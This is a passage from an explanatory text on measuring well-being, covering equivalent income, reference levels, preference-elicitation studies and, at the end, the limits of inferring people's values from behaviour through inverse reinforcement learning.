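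If we keep dominance, we have to value each list the same no matter whose life it describes. With equal weights, (6, 2) and (2, 6) are worth 8 points each, and the other two lives are worth 6 each. An official using these weights would tell Ida that she is better off with (6, 2) and Jon that he is better off with (2, 6), and both would disagree. Other weights could satisfy one of them but never both. Fleurbaey calls a measure perfectionist if it ignores the person's own preferences, and shows that dominance leads to such measures.

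If we keep the personal-preference principle instead, we have to accept that someone can have less of everything and still be better off. In Fleurbaey's explanation, Ida, with (6, 2), may be far from the mix of goods she wants, while Jon, with (5, 1), is close to his. We could make Ida better off by giving her (1, 5), which Jon would consider much worse than what he has. Such a ranking can be plausible, since a violinist who has lost two fingers may well be worse off than a translator who has lost three and earns slightly less.

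Fleurbaey shows that the conflict also arises when we compare people's capabilities, the sets of lives open to them, instead of the lives they lead. A large set may contain little that the person wants. He grants that a badly composed set does less harm than a badly composed life, because it leaves some choice, but it would be better still to let people's preferences help shape the set.

### Keeping part of dominance

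Fleurbaey and colleagues give up dominance in general but keep it for some comparisons. If two people are both healthy, it seems natural to say that the richer one is better off. This is less clear if both are ill, because the richer one may care more about health and be willing to give up much of his income to recover. So we could apply dominance only to a chosen set of lives, such as those in good health.

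For any two lives in the set, one must have at least as much of everything as the other, so the lives form a path along which things only get better. If two lives each had more of something than the other, people could rank them differently and the circle would return.

Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that, under modest technical assumptions, this leaves only one way to compare people. For each person, we find the point on the path that she considers exactly as good as her own life. The person whose point is further along the path is better off.

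We can apply this to Ida and Jon using a path of balanced lives (k, k), which give equal points to income and health. Ida values such a life at k + 4k = 5k. Her life (6, 2) is worth 14 to her, so it is as good as a balanced life with k = 14 / 5 = 2.8.

| Person and life | Equally good balanced life |
|---|---|
| Ida with (1, 5) | (4.2, 4.2) |
| Jon with (5, 1) | (4.2, 4.2) |
| Ida with (6, 2) | (2.8, 2.8) |
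| Jon with (2, 6) | (2.8, 2.8) |

The circle no longer arises with this measure. Each person is better off with the life they prefer, and Jon with (5, 1) is better off than Ida with (6, 2), although she has more of both goods. Economists call this kind of measure ray utility. *Well-being measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021) mentions a version for studying poverty, in which the path runs through the life that is exactly at the poverty line in every dimension.

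This also answers an old objection to Rawls, who wanted to compare people by an index of primary goods, things like income and opportunities that people need for almost any plan of life. Arneson argued in 1990 that such an index must either impose one view of the good life or become a measure of welfare like the ones Rawls rejected. Fleurbaey answers this dilemma, like the supposed choice between paternalism and subjective welfarism, by using each person's own weights and ignoring levels of satisfaction. This requires more information, because we have to know how Ida ranks her life against balanced lives that neither she nor Jon leads.

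### Equivalent income

The most widely used measure of this kind follows a path on which income rises while everything else stays at a reference level. Write a life as ℓ = (y, x), where y is income and x is everything else, and let x̃ be the reference level of everything else. A person's equivalent income y* is the income that satisfies

(y, x) I (y*, x̃).

She is indifferent between her actual life and a life with income y* and everything else at the reference level. Her equivalent income, y*, is therefore her actual income minus the income she would give up to reach that level.

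Suppose that Ann and Bob are both ill and that full health is the reference.

| | Income | Would give up for full health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | €30,000 | €12,000 | €18,000 |
| Bob | €25,000 | €3,000 | €22,000 |

Bob is better off, though he earns €5,000 less than Ann. The table does not show how ill they are. If Bob is somewhat sicker than Ann, he is better off by this measure despite having both less income and worse health, because his illness matters much less to him.

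The same method applies to Marta, who earns €2,000 a month. Suppose, as before, that she would give up between 12% and 20% of her pay to work days, depending on how someone presents the facts to her. If we take day work as the reference, her equivalent income is between €1,600 and €1,760. A colleague who earns €1,800 on the day shift and is otherwise in the same position is better off than Marta.

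### Standards, tastes and adaptation

Equivalent income does not depend on how satisfied people say they are. If Ann starts to expect more from life, her satisfaction score may fall from 7 to 5, but her equivalent income stays at €18,000 as long as she would still give up the same amount of income for health. If she comes to care less about health and would give up only €5,000 for it, her equivalent income rises to €25,000 and she overtakes Bob. The measure therefore satisfies the same-preference principle, because it changes with the weights in a person's ordering but not with the standard she uses to rate her life.

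Jill's higher standards therefore do not entitle her to any of Jack's money. Louis has no claim either. If he is healthy and everything else in his life is at the reference level, his equivalent income equals his actual income, whether he spends it on claret or milk.

How Paul compares with Fred depends on the reference prices. Each has €200 a month for leisure, so their equivalent incomes for leisure are equal if the reference prices are the ones they actually pay. But we can also treat the price of photography as part of Paul's circumstances and set its reference price at €10 a day, the same as fishing. Paul's four days of photography would then cost only €40, so his equivalent income for leisure would be €40, while Fred's would still be €200. Whoever picks the reference price decides how much of the cost of his taste Paul should bear, and the formula doesn't settle that.

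Equivalent income also deals well with people whose satisfaction has adapted. A cheerful patient who would pay a large part of her income for normal bowels has an equivalent income well below her actual income, however satisfied she says she is. The measure does less well if her ordering has adapted too, because if she would no longer pay anything to be healthy, her equivalent income equals her actual income, as if she had lost nothing.

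Adaptation can hide only so much, because nobody's equivalent income can be higher than their actual income if the reference is a level they would all like to reach. Jayamma's equivalent income would not rise even if she resigned herself completely to her pay at the brick kiln. But this limit does not help when the loss does not appear in income. A woman in a wealthy household who has learned not to mind that she is never allowed to go out alone would seem to be doing very well.

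### Choosing the reference

The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson argued in 1988 that the choice of reference levels is arbitrary. This choice affects the results. If Ann and Bob are equally ill and we use their present health as the reference, neither has to give up any income to reach it. Ann's equivalent income is then €30,000 and Bob's is €25,000, so Ann is better off.

Decancq and colleagues reply that the choice of reference level is a value judgement, but not an arbitrary one. They ask whether we would accept comparing people by income alone if everyone were at the reference level. We would if everyone were in full health. If a new drug cured both Ann and Bob, she would be better off with €30,000 than he would be with €25,000, and it would be odd to object that she cares more about health, since both have it. We would not accept the comparison at their present level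 of illness, because it would be wrong to ignore how much more the illness matters to Ann than to Bob. This is a convincing defence of full health as the reference.

The test is harder to apply to working hours. Some people love their work, while others can get only unpleasant jobs and want to spend as little time in them as possible, so no number of hours would seem normal to everyone. One solution is to give each person their own reference, such as the hours they would most like to work. The gap between someone's income and equivalent income then measures, in money, how much they lose by working more or less than that. But a man who would like to draw his full salary for one hour's work a week would have a very low equivalent income, and many people would doubt that he is so badly off.

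Other goods, perhaps including knowledge or the beauty of one's surroundings, have no upper limit. If we set the reference level for such a good extremely high, people might give up nearly all their income to reach it, so every equivalent income would be close to zero. Decancq and colleagues suggest using the median or some upper bound, but admit that this is ad hoc. An analyst could at least try several reference levels and trust only the comparisons that come out the same each time.

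### Transfers from the worse off to the better off

Blackorby and Donaldson's other objection did more to discourage economists from using the measure. Suppose the government takes €1,000 from Ann and gives it to Bob. To be in full health, Ann would give up €11,100 if she earned €29,000, and Bob would give up €3,100 if he earned €26,000.

| | Equivalent income before | Equivalent income after |
|---|---|---|
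| Ann | €18,000 | €17,900 |
| Bob | €22,000 | €22,900 |

Ann loses only €100 of equivalent income because she mainly lacks health, and extra money does little to make up for that. Bob gains €900. A government that wants the largest total equivalent income will approve the transfer, although it takes money from Ann, who is worse off. A government that gives some priority to the worse off will also approve it, unless it counts a euro of Ann's equivalent income as worth more than nine of Bob's.

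Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that economists should not base decisions about social welfare on such measures. Adler and Decancq describe two other responses. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet keep the measure and conclude that a government should give absolute priority to whoever is worst off. This principle rules out the transfer, but it is very demanding, since it also rules out a large benefit for a million people if the worst-off person would lose a cent. Kristof Bosmans and colleagues question whether a government should approve every transfer from richer to poorer people when they care about different things, because the goods may be very valuable to the person who gives them up and nearly worthless to the person who receives them.

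The objection is serious for a government that plans to add up equivalent incomes, but it gives no reason to doubt that Ann is worse off than Bob. The transfer looks wrong because we accept that she is worse off. Decancq and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise for any measure based on people's own orderings.

### People who have never been healthy

To calculate Ann's equivalent income, we need to know how she would trade income for health in a life quite different from the one she leads. Decancq and colleagues ask whether someone who has been ill for a long time, or disabled from birth, can make such a judgement. If she cannot, we can sometimes use a range of values instead.

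Suppose Ann is sure she would give up €10,000 for full health but not €14,000. Bob is sure he would give up €1,000 but not €4,000. Carl, who earns €26,000 and has been ill since birth, would give up €2,000 but not €16,000, and has no idea about any amount in between.

| | Lowest equivalent income | Highest equivalent income |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | €16,000 | €20,000 |
| Bob | €21,000 | €24,000 |
| Carl | €10,000 | €24,000 |

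Bob is still better off than Ann, because his lowest figure is above her highest. We cannot rank Carl, because his range overlaps both of theirs. Decancq and colleagues mention less strict rules that rank more people at the risk of some mistakes, but avoid the worst ones. One such rule would be to compare the lowest figures, which makes Carl the worst off. If that is wrong, we have overlooked Ann, who has at least €16,000. Treating Ann as the worst off could have meant overlooking Carl when he might have only €10,000.

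Ranges help when people are unsure, but not if Carl is quite certain that he would give up nothing for health, because then his range is a single figure, €26,000. He may be right, since he knows his own life far better than an official does, or he may care little about health because he has never had it. His equivalent income is the same in both cases, so we would have to learn his reasons some other way.

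### Using gambles

Equivalent income uses only the order in which people rank lives. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, building on work by Harsanyi, also uses the gambles they would accept. He starts with a very good life and a very bad one, each chosen so that anyone living it would be as well off as anyone else living it, whatever their preferences. He assigns the good life a value of 1 and the bad life a value of 0, then uses people's preferences over gambles between the two to place every other life on the scale, as in Voorhoeve's figures for the artist.

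In general, if u is a utility function that represents someone's choices between gambles, her well-being is

w(ℓ, R) = s × u(ℓ) + t,

where R now includes her ranking of gambles, and the two chosen lives determine the numbers s (which is positive) and t for each kind of preference.

The two methods can disagree about people who rank all lives in the same order. Suppose Cora has the same income, illness and ranking of lives as Ann but is more cautious. Ann would exchange her life for a gamble between the very good life and the very bad one if the chance of the very good life were at least 60%, while Cora would require at least 85%. Adler's method therefore assigns 0.6 to Ann and 0.85 to Cora, although both have an equivalent income of €18,000. Supporters of equivalent income object that neither life contains any risk, so it is hard to see why Cora's caution should make her better off.

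Adler answers that people must also be able to use a theory of well-being to decide which risks are worth taking, and argues that orderings of lives alone cannot guide them consistently. Suppose that Ann and Cora are equally well off, and would also be equally well off in the very good life and in the very bad one. Suppose also that each can take a gamble with a 70% chance of the very good life. Adler holds that two gambles are equally good if they offer the same chances of the same levels of well-being, so this gamble is as good for Ann as for Cora. But if we respect their preferences, the gamble is better than Ann's present life and worse than Cora's, which is a contradiction because their present lives are equally good.

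The argument is valid, but we could avoid its conclusion that Cora is better off by rejecting the claim that gambles offering the same levels of well-being are equally good for everyone. A gamble may be worse for Cora simply because she hates risk. Adler's scale also assumes that an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount of well-being is neither good nor bad. Without this assumption, Cora's 85% would not show that her present life is close to the best one, because it might reflect a dislike of gambling with her well-being.

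Adler does not avoid the problem of choosing a reference either. Someone still has to pick two lives that are equally good for people with very different values, and a different choice can change who is judged worse off.

In practice, the two measures sometimes give similar results. Adler and Decancq report a study of about 20,000 Germans in which the two agreed more closely with each other than either did with income, satisfaction or an index with fixed weights, both on who was in the worst-off tenth and on how people ranked. But they differed substantially in a study of whether life in Russia improved between 1995 and 2005.

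### One list for everyone

Nussbaum and Sen avoid many of these difficulties by not relying on each person's own weights. Nussbaum's list has ten capabilities, including play and affiliation with other people. She does not think more of one can make up for too little of another, so she would count anyone below the minimum in even one as deprived. This is a clear rule for finding people who lack something essential, but it only sorts people into two groups, so we cannot use it to judge whether someone just below one minimum is better off than someone far below five.

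To rank people more finely, one needs weights. The United Nations' Human Development Index averages a country's achievements in income, education and health. Researchers can calculate similar averages for individuals, and these satisfy dominance. Adler and Decancq say that the philosophical literature on objective goods has no ready-made theory for setting the weights. They think one could treat the weights as the assessor's preferences. On the OECD's Better Life Index website, for example, visitors choose their own weights for eleven aspects of life and see how countries compare. This at least makes clear where the weights come from, but a visitor who cares mostly about income will still judge Ida's life by something close to Jon's ordering.

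Sen favours public debate, but Decancq and colleagues ask what its result would represent. If it is a compromise between people's preferences, the majority or the most outspoken may get their way. If the debate changes people's preferences until they agree, we need to know that the debate was good before we give the agreement any authority.

Many governments avoid weights by publishing separate figures for income, health, education and so on. These figures don't show whether the same people are deprived in several ways. If half of a country's people are poor and half have no access to higher education, the figures are the same whether these are two different halves of the population or the same people. To tell the difference, one has to consider all these aspects of each person's life together before aggregating across people.

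A common list is still useful for babies and for adults whose deprivation has shaped their orderings. A government could also use the list to guarantee everyone a minimum of health care and schooling, while using equivalent income to judge who is worse off. This does not bring back the contradiction, because the guarantee does not imply that Ida is better off with (6, 2) than with (1, 5), only that the government owes her the same minimum in either case.

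## Measuring life projects in practice

Ann's equivalent income of €18,000 depended on an invented figure, the €12,000 she would give up for full health. For real people, economists have to estimate that figure. In *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income*, Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues (2024) review three ways of doing so. Economists can observe what people choose, ask them what they would give up, or use satisfaction scores to work out how much each part of life matters to them.

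### Choices and direct questions

Economists can estimate how people trade income against leisure by comparing many workers who face different wages and taxes. They have similarly valued longer life from the risks people accept for money. Like any inference from choices, these methods assume that people knew their options, were free to take them and did not act out of habit or dread. Such methods are also of little use for most illnesses, because people hardly choose their illnesses.

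Direct questions can cover anything a respondent can imagine. Da Costa and colleagues describe a survey of 542 people in the Marseille area about their health problems over the previous 12 months. Interviewers first asked whether people would have preferred a lower income with none of these problems. Those who said yes then picked a card showing how much less they would have been willing to spend each month, on top of what they would have saved on treatment. The amounts ranged from €0 to more than €1,500. Someone with €2,000 a month who picks €300 has an equivalent income of €1,700.

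This method gives a figure for each person who answers, but about 20% of the Marseille sample refused or did not know what to say. In a group of 435 respondents, 20% said they would not have accepted any cut in income to avoid their health problems. Some of them may have been only slightly ill, and others may have had no money to spare. But some people reject the idea of paying for health, and recording a zero for them would wrongly imply that their illness does not affect their well-being.

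Researchers can also describe imaginary lives and ask people to choose between them or rate them. In one survey, 800 older adults each rated seven lives that differed in health, income, social contact and how people spent their time. Such questions show how several dimensions matter at once, but nobody can answer enough of them to reveal a complete ordering, so researchers usually pool the answers and estimate average trade-offs for groups.

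### Keeping the weights and discarding the level

Fleurbaey and colleagues reject satisfaction scores as a measure of well-being but use them as evidence about R. If people's scores are consistent with their own rankings, the effects of income and health on those scores show how much health matters to them relative to income.

The usual version of the method is log-linear:

S = α + β ln y + γz

Here y is income and z is health. A regression estimates the weights β and γ, and α stands for everything else that affects the score, including high or low aspirations. Because the formula uses the logarithm of income, a 10% raise adds the same amount to a rich person's score as to a poor person's.

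At the reference level of health z̄, the equivalent income y* must give the same score as the person's actual life:

α + β ln y + γz = α + β ln y* + γz̄

Solving for y* gives

y* = y × exp[(γ/β)(z − z̄)].

The term α cancels out. Jack and Jill would therefore have the same equivalent income if they had the same income, health and weights, even though Jill gives her life a much lower score.

Fleurbaey and colleagues applied the method to 5,340 Russians surveyed in 2000, who rated their satisfaction and their health from 1 to 5. They used household spending, adjusted for household size, in place of income. The estimated weights were 0.216 for the logarithm of spending and 0.242 for health. (Their equation also has a small linear term in spending, which hardly changes the result.) For someone one step below the best health,

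y*/y = exp(−0.242/0.216) = exp(−1.12) ≈ 0.33.

Being one step lower in health is therefore as bad as losing about two thirds of one's income, and being two steps lower is as bad as losing 89% of it. More than half of the respondents were two steps below the top health level.

Few people would believe that a Russian in middling health would give up 89% of her income to be perfectly well. The figure may be too high for at least two reasons. First, if a survey measures income inaccurately, the regression will underestimate β. If the true β were twice as large, one step of health would be worth 43% of income instead of 67%. Satisfied people may also earn more because they are satisfied, and Da Costa and colleagues report that studies correcting for this problem also find considerably larger effects of income. Second, cheerful people may rate both their health and their lives highly, which would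 make γ too large.

The single pair of weights also hides large differences between groups. When Fleurbaey and colleagues let the weights vary, health mattered more to older and more educated people. Their estimates imply that one step of health is worth about 30% of income to a younger person without higher education, but about 82% to an older person with it. These figures are also averages, so individuals in either group may have quite different priorities.

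### What belongs to the life and what to the standard

The cancellation works only if the researcher has correctly separated the parts of a person's life from the influences on her standard. Education could be both a part of her life and an influence on her standard. More educated Russians were no more satisfied than others, perhaps because they valued their education but also expected more from life. The regression cannot separate these effects, so Fleurbaey and colleagues had to decide how to treat education, and they left it out of the list ℓ.

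Health and income raise the same problem. In the simple model S = 5 + v − a, suppose falling ill lowers v by 2, but the person gets used to it and lowers her aspirations, a, by 1. Her score then drops by only 1, so the regression underestimates the loss by half. If adaptation to income also halves the estimated weight of income, the ratio γ/β is still correct. The ratio is wrong when people adapt more to one than to the other. If they adapt more to illness than to income, the method underestimates how much income they would give up to be healthy.

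Following the same people over time helps to remove the effects of lasting differences between them, such as how cheerful they tend to be, but not the effects of aspirations that change along with health.

### Who counts as worst off in Russia

Fleurbaey and colleagues compared the worst-off fifth of Russians under several measures. The spending figures are averages, adjusted for household size.

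| Worst-off fifth by | Spending | Health (1 to 5) | Age | Widowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1,088 | 2.96 | 48 | 20% |
| Equivalent income | 2,096 | 2.26 | 60 | 28% |
| Satisfaction | 3,409 | 2.85 | 47 | 17% |

The least satisfied people spent about three times as much as the poorest, and they were younger and healthier than those with the lowest equivalent incomes. A government that used satisfaction scores to decide whom to help would overlook many old and ill people who had come to expect little.

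Although the weights came from satisfaction scores, the rank correlation between equivalent income and satisfaction was only 0.33 (on a scale where 1 means identical rankings). Equivalent income correlated much more strongly with health (0.64) and spending (0.59). The correlation with health partly reflects health's very large weight in the regression. With a smaller weight, more of the people ranked worst off would be poor but in reasonable health.

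In *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015) used several rounds of the same survey, from 1995 to 2003, and found that different groups are worst off depending on whether well-being is measured by spending, satisfaction or equivalent income.

### Eighteen European countries

*Beyond GDP* (Decancq and Schokkaert, 2014) used the satisfaction method to compare 18 European countries in 2008 and 2010, with about 52,000 observations. Besides income, it included health, unemployment, contact with friends and feelings of safety. Norway came first in 2008 on both average income and average equivalent income. Denmark ranked higher on equivalent income than on income, while Germany and the Netherlands ranked lower.

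Inequality was much greater in every country when Decancq and Schokkaert measured it by equivalent income. People with low incomes also tend to have worse health and fewer social contacts. In Greece, average equivalent income fell by about 9% a year between 2008 and 2010, or by 25% a year when they gave extra weight to the worst off. Average income also fell in Sweden, Belgium and Spain, but average equivalent income rose there. In Spain, though, the change was strongly negative when they gave the worst off extra weight.

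The low ranking of Germany and the Netherlands is less certain. Much of it is explained by poor self-rated health, and other research suggests that Germans and Dutch people rate their health lower than objective information would justify. Equivalent income removes differences in how people use the satisfaction scale, but not differences in how they use the health scale. Decancq and Schokkaert also could not allow for lasting differences in personality, because the survey interviewed different people each time.

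### Choices and satisfaction compared

In their earlier study of single people in Britain, Akay, Bargain and Jara found that working hours and satisfaction answers imply similar average values for leisure, but different values for some groups. In *"Fair" Welfare Comparisons with Heterogeneous Tastes* (2019), they asked whether these differences change who counts as worse off. They used 4,549 observations from 1996 to 2005 to estimate people's orderings over income and leisure twice, once from the hours people worked, given their wages, taxes and benefits, and once from their satisfaction with their income and free time.

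They then calculated each person's equivalent income with zero working hours as the reference, which is the income that, without any work, would be as good for her as her actual income and hours. The rankings based on choices and on satisfaction had a correlation of 0.92. Switching from choices to satisfaction made no statistically significant difference to the rank of 77% of individuals, and 80% of the people in the worst-off fifth by one method were also in the worst-off fifth by the other.

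This is reassuring for researchers who have only one kind of data, but it does not show that the two methods find the same preferences. Both calculations use the same incomes and hours, so they would produce similar rankings even from somewhat different weights. For people who do not work, the agreement is automatic because they are already at the reference, so their equivalent income equals their income whatever their preferences are. Imprecise estimates can also make a real difference statistically insignificant. Among the 23% whose ranks did differ significantly, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.57.

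The agreement also depends on the measure. When Akay and colleagues instead used the hourly wage that would let a person with no other income live as well as she does now, the correlation fell to 0.76, and the two methods agreed on only 63% of the worst-off fifth. The correlation was 0.69 when they kept the original measure but replaced satisfaction with income and leisure with overall life satisfaction.

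Men and Londoners tended to rank higher when the estimates came from choices, because their working hours imply a lower value for leisure than their satisfaction answers do. Which ranking to trust depends on why these people work so much. If they cannot get the hours they want, satisfaction is probably the better guide. If they have aims besides their own satisfaction, such as supporting relatives, their hours may be better evidence of what they value. Even perfect agreement between the two methods would not prove that either was right, since a person who has resigned herself to long hours may work them and say she is satisfied.

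The study covers only income and leisure, and leaves out couples, the self-employed and people looking for work. In other studies, the methods often give different amounts. Da Costa and colleagues mention studies of urban regeneration in Britain and of Olympic gold medals in which satisfaction data implied that people would pay far more than they said they would when asked directly.

### Hypothetical answers

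Many researchers have compared what people say they would pay with what they pay when the money is real. In the reviews that Da Costa and colleagues cite, the stated amount is about twice the real one on average, and 1.4 times as large in the median comparison. Errors of this size could change who counts as worse off. In the earlier example, Ann's equivalent income is €18,000 and Bob's is €22,000. If both had stated twice what they would really give up for full health, Ann's would be €24,000 and Bob's €23,500.

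But researchers cannot correct for this bias by halving every answer, because most of the evidence concerns the environment, and in health the bias may go the other way. In one pair of reviews, the average value of avoiding a statistical death was $10.3 million when researchers asked people and $13.5 million when they inferred it from behaviour. The estimates from behaviour may also be less reliable, since people often misjudge small risks. Researchers have tried warning respondents that people tend to exaggerate and reminding them of their budgets, with limited success.

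People may also misunderstand the question. In a study of 52 people, some were puzzled that they would have less to spend after getting well, because they expected to earn more if they were healthy. To measure the value of health itself, an interviewer has to tell people to imagine that their earnings stay the same, which makes the imagined life less realistic.

### Ranges instead of points

People asked directly for their equivalent income often have no exact figure in mind. Da Costa and colleagues describe a method that narrows down the figure through a series of choices and lets people answer "I don't know". Suppose Ann is ill and earns €30,000. An interviewer asks whether she would prefer full health with €15,000 to her current life, and she says no. The interviewer then offers full health with €22,500, halfway between €15,000 and her current income, and she says she would prefer that.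 When the interviewer lowers the offer to full health with €18,750, she says she doesn't know, and the questions stop. Her equivalent income is between €15,000 and €22,500.

If Bob goes through the same procedure, he refuses €12,500 and €18,750 and cannot decide about €21,875. His range is €18,750 to €25,000, which overlaps with Ann's. But in the earlier figures, Ann is sure that hers is at most €20,000 and Bob is sure that his is at least €21,000, so the ranges overlap only because the interviewer stopped too soon. A few more questions near the ends of the ranges would show that Bob is better off.

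In an American survey of 2,575 people that used this method, 17.5% made choices that no consistent ordering could explain if more income and better health are always preferable. The answers of about 72% did not fit the Cobb–Douglas function, a common formula closely related to the log-linear one. This is a serious problem for any study that applies one formula to everybody.

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert have also proposed ranges of equivalent income for people whose preferences depend on the situation. Like Bernheim and Rangel, they leave two lives unranked if a person's choices between them conflict. The range then covers the conflicting choices.

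A Dutch survey suggests that such gaps in people's preferences are often real. It asked people about their trade-offs both directly and through a series of choices. Those with precise preferences answered consistently across the two methods, while those with less complete preferences were less consistent. If an analyst forces the second group to name a single figure, their answer will partly depend on the method used.

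### Judgement or opinion

A life project is an informed judgement, and none of these methods guarantees one. Someone filling in a questionnaire may never have considered how much income she would give up to be healthy. Research in behavioural economics suggests that people often construct such preferences on the spot, taking cues from the wording of the question or the first figure they see. Da Costa and colleagues cite a recommendation that survey researchers help people build defensible preferences rather than try to uncover existing ones.

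A judgement that someone forms during an interview can still be her own, provided that she has the relevant facts and enough time, and that her answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Researchers can also ask again later to check whether her opinion is stable, though a stable opinion can still be uninformed. In the survey of older adults, 154 people rated imaginary lives five times between May and December 2020. Six out of ten tests showed no significant change in the weights, which is modest evidence of stability.

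Direct questions can come closest to informed judgement, because an interviewer can supply facts and ask people to reconsider. People who report their satisfaction know the life they are rating, but their scores don't show what they would conclude after learning more about the alternatives. The regression on satisfaction scores also assigns each person the average weights of their group, which may match nobody's judgement. Choices reflect only what the person knew at the time.

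It is also hard to evaluate a policy that changes the preferences used to evaluate it. Suppose a city replaces many of its roads with tram lines. Residents who preferred driving may come to prefer trams, and not just because they have learned more about them. As with the artist who might become a banker, the change can then be bad by their old preferences and good by their new ones. An economist could look for the preference that best fits the residents' other values, but a large enough change to the city may alter those values too.

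One response is to treat preferences as fuzzy evidence that sets only a range for how good or bad the change is for people. Other evidence about their well-being can then narrow the range. If residents would have paid €200 a year to keep the roads but would now pay €300 a year to keep the trams, the range runs from a loss of €200 to a gain of €300. Data on their health, accidents and time with friends might show that a gain is more likely.

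This approach suits life projects well because it respects people's own rankings wherever these are clear. However, someone must decide how much the additional evidence counts. If the trams improve residents' health but leave them less time with friends, the economist needs weights for the two, and the trams may have changed the residents' own weights.

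## Why behaviour alone does not determine a person's values

Some computer scientists want machines to learn what people want by watching what they do. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, computes the goals that would explain observed behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that these researchers and the economists who estimate preferences from choices separately developed very similar mathematics. Both groups face the difficulty that someone who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could still be unable to tell what she values. The difficulty gets worse if she sometimes makes mistakes.

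### States, actions and rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and how likely each action is to lead to each new state. The programmer also supplies a reward r(s, a), a number for taking action a in state s. (Capital R stands for a person's life project.) The computer then searches for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that maximizes total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

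A reward for chess is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A reward for cleaning a table or driving considerately is much harder to write. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell therefore started from an observed policy and asked which rewards would make it the best one.

Inverse reinforcement learning can work well on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved the recommended routes by 16–24%. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that learning a person's preferences requires finding the true reward, even though imitating their behaviour does not.

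Ng and Russell knew that many rewards fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example: a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred those that make the observed action clearly better than the next best one, and those that are small and mostly zero. These criteria narrow the choice, but they are no reason to think the chosen reward is the true one.

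More sensible rewards can fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose that each month Marta can stay on her current shift or ask to move, and that she values a reward next month at 90% of the same reward now. The numbers below are invented.

| What Marta does this month | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works nights and stays | 0 | 0 |
| Works nights and asks to move | −10 | −1 |
| Works days and stays | 1 | 0 |
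| Works days and asks to move | −9 | −19 |

Under the first reward, Marta is better off in a month of days than in a month of nights, but she finds asking to move very unpleasant. Asking to move to days lowers her reward by 10 now and the better shift adds 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 later, a net loss of 1. Under the second reward, the two shifts are equally good and asking to move to days lowers her reward by 1, so the net loss is also 1. Moving from days to nights is a net loss of 19 under both. Marta therefore stays on whichever shift she has, and an observer could watch her on both for years without learning which reward is hers. But if the company put her on days without her having to ask, she would gain 10 in total under the first reward and nothing under the second.

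The second reward comes from the first by a general formula:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here γ is the discount factor (0.9), s′ is the next state, and h can assign any number to each state, in this case 0 to nights and 10 to days. Whatever h adds when she enters a state is later subtracted, so her choices do not change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity is a property of the model, whichever method is used to estimate rewards.

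Economists often avoid the problem by fixing the reward of one action in every state. If they fix the reward for staying at 0, only the second column remains. But they have then assumed that days are no better than nights, when they needed to find out whether that is true. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption of this kind can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give false predictions when circumstances change.

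A better remedy is to watch the person under different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that if people choose with some randomness, an observer can recover their reward, up to a constant, by watching them act on it with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. If Marta valued next month's reward at 95% of this month's, the later gains from days would be worth 19 under the first reward and she would move, but under the second she would still stay.

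### Choices with some randomness

Real people do not always do the same thing in the same situation. Researchers usually allow for this with a noisy-choice model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)).

Q(a) is the value of action a, including what it leads to later, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the best one.

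Suppose a vegetarian café is worth 2 to a diner, a doughnut shop is worth 1, and β is 1. She goes to the café with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 0.73. If the café were worth 3, the probability would be about 0.88.

An observer can also work backwards from how often she chooses each option. If she goes to the café 73% of the time, then β times the difference in value is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. The observer cannot work out the level of either value from these frequencies.

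They also do not show whether she ever makes a mistake. Economists usually attribute the randomness to reasons that only the chooser knows. For example, she may go to the doughnut shop on days when she really would enjoy a doughnut more. Others treat the randomness as error. The formula and the data are the same under both interpretations, but 27% of her meals are mistakes under the second and none are under the first.

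The noisy-choice model allows only one kind of error, because it assumes that a person is always more likely to choose the better option. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Under the noisy-choice model, the best explanation for the daily smoking is that this person values smoking highly.

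### Goals and decision procedures

To allow for systematic mistakes, one has to work out both what a person wants and how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the decision procedure a planner. A planner p takes a reward r and turns it into a policy π:

p(r) = π.

The person's biases and errors are all part of p. An observer sees only π, and many combinations of p and r produce the same π. In the invented example below, the first number in each pair is the reward for what Marta takes and the second is the reward for what she turns down.

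| Choice | Marta takes | Under r | Under −r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night or day shift | Nights | 2, 1 | −2, −1 |
| Tea or coffee | Tea | 5, 3 | −5, −3 |
| Bus or a long walk home | Bus | 4, 0 | −4, 0 |

If Marta is perfectly rational and has reward r, she takes the option with the higher number each time. If she is perfectly self-defeating and has reward −r, she takes the option with the lower number each time. The two Martas behave identically, although everything that is good for one is bad for the other. If we write −p for the planner that always does the opposite of what p would do, then

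(−p)(−r) = p(r) = π.

A third possible version of Marta is rational about drinks and buses but chooses the wrong shift because she dreads change. Her true rewards are 1 for nights and 2 for days. She also makes the choices in the table, and she is the version that matches what Marta believes on reflection.

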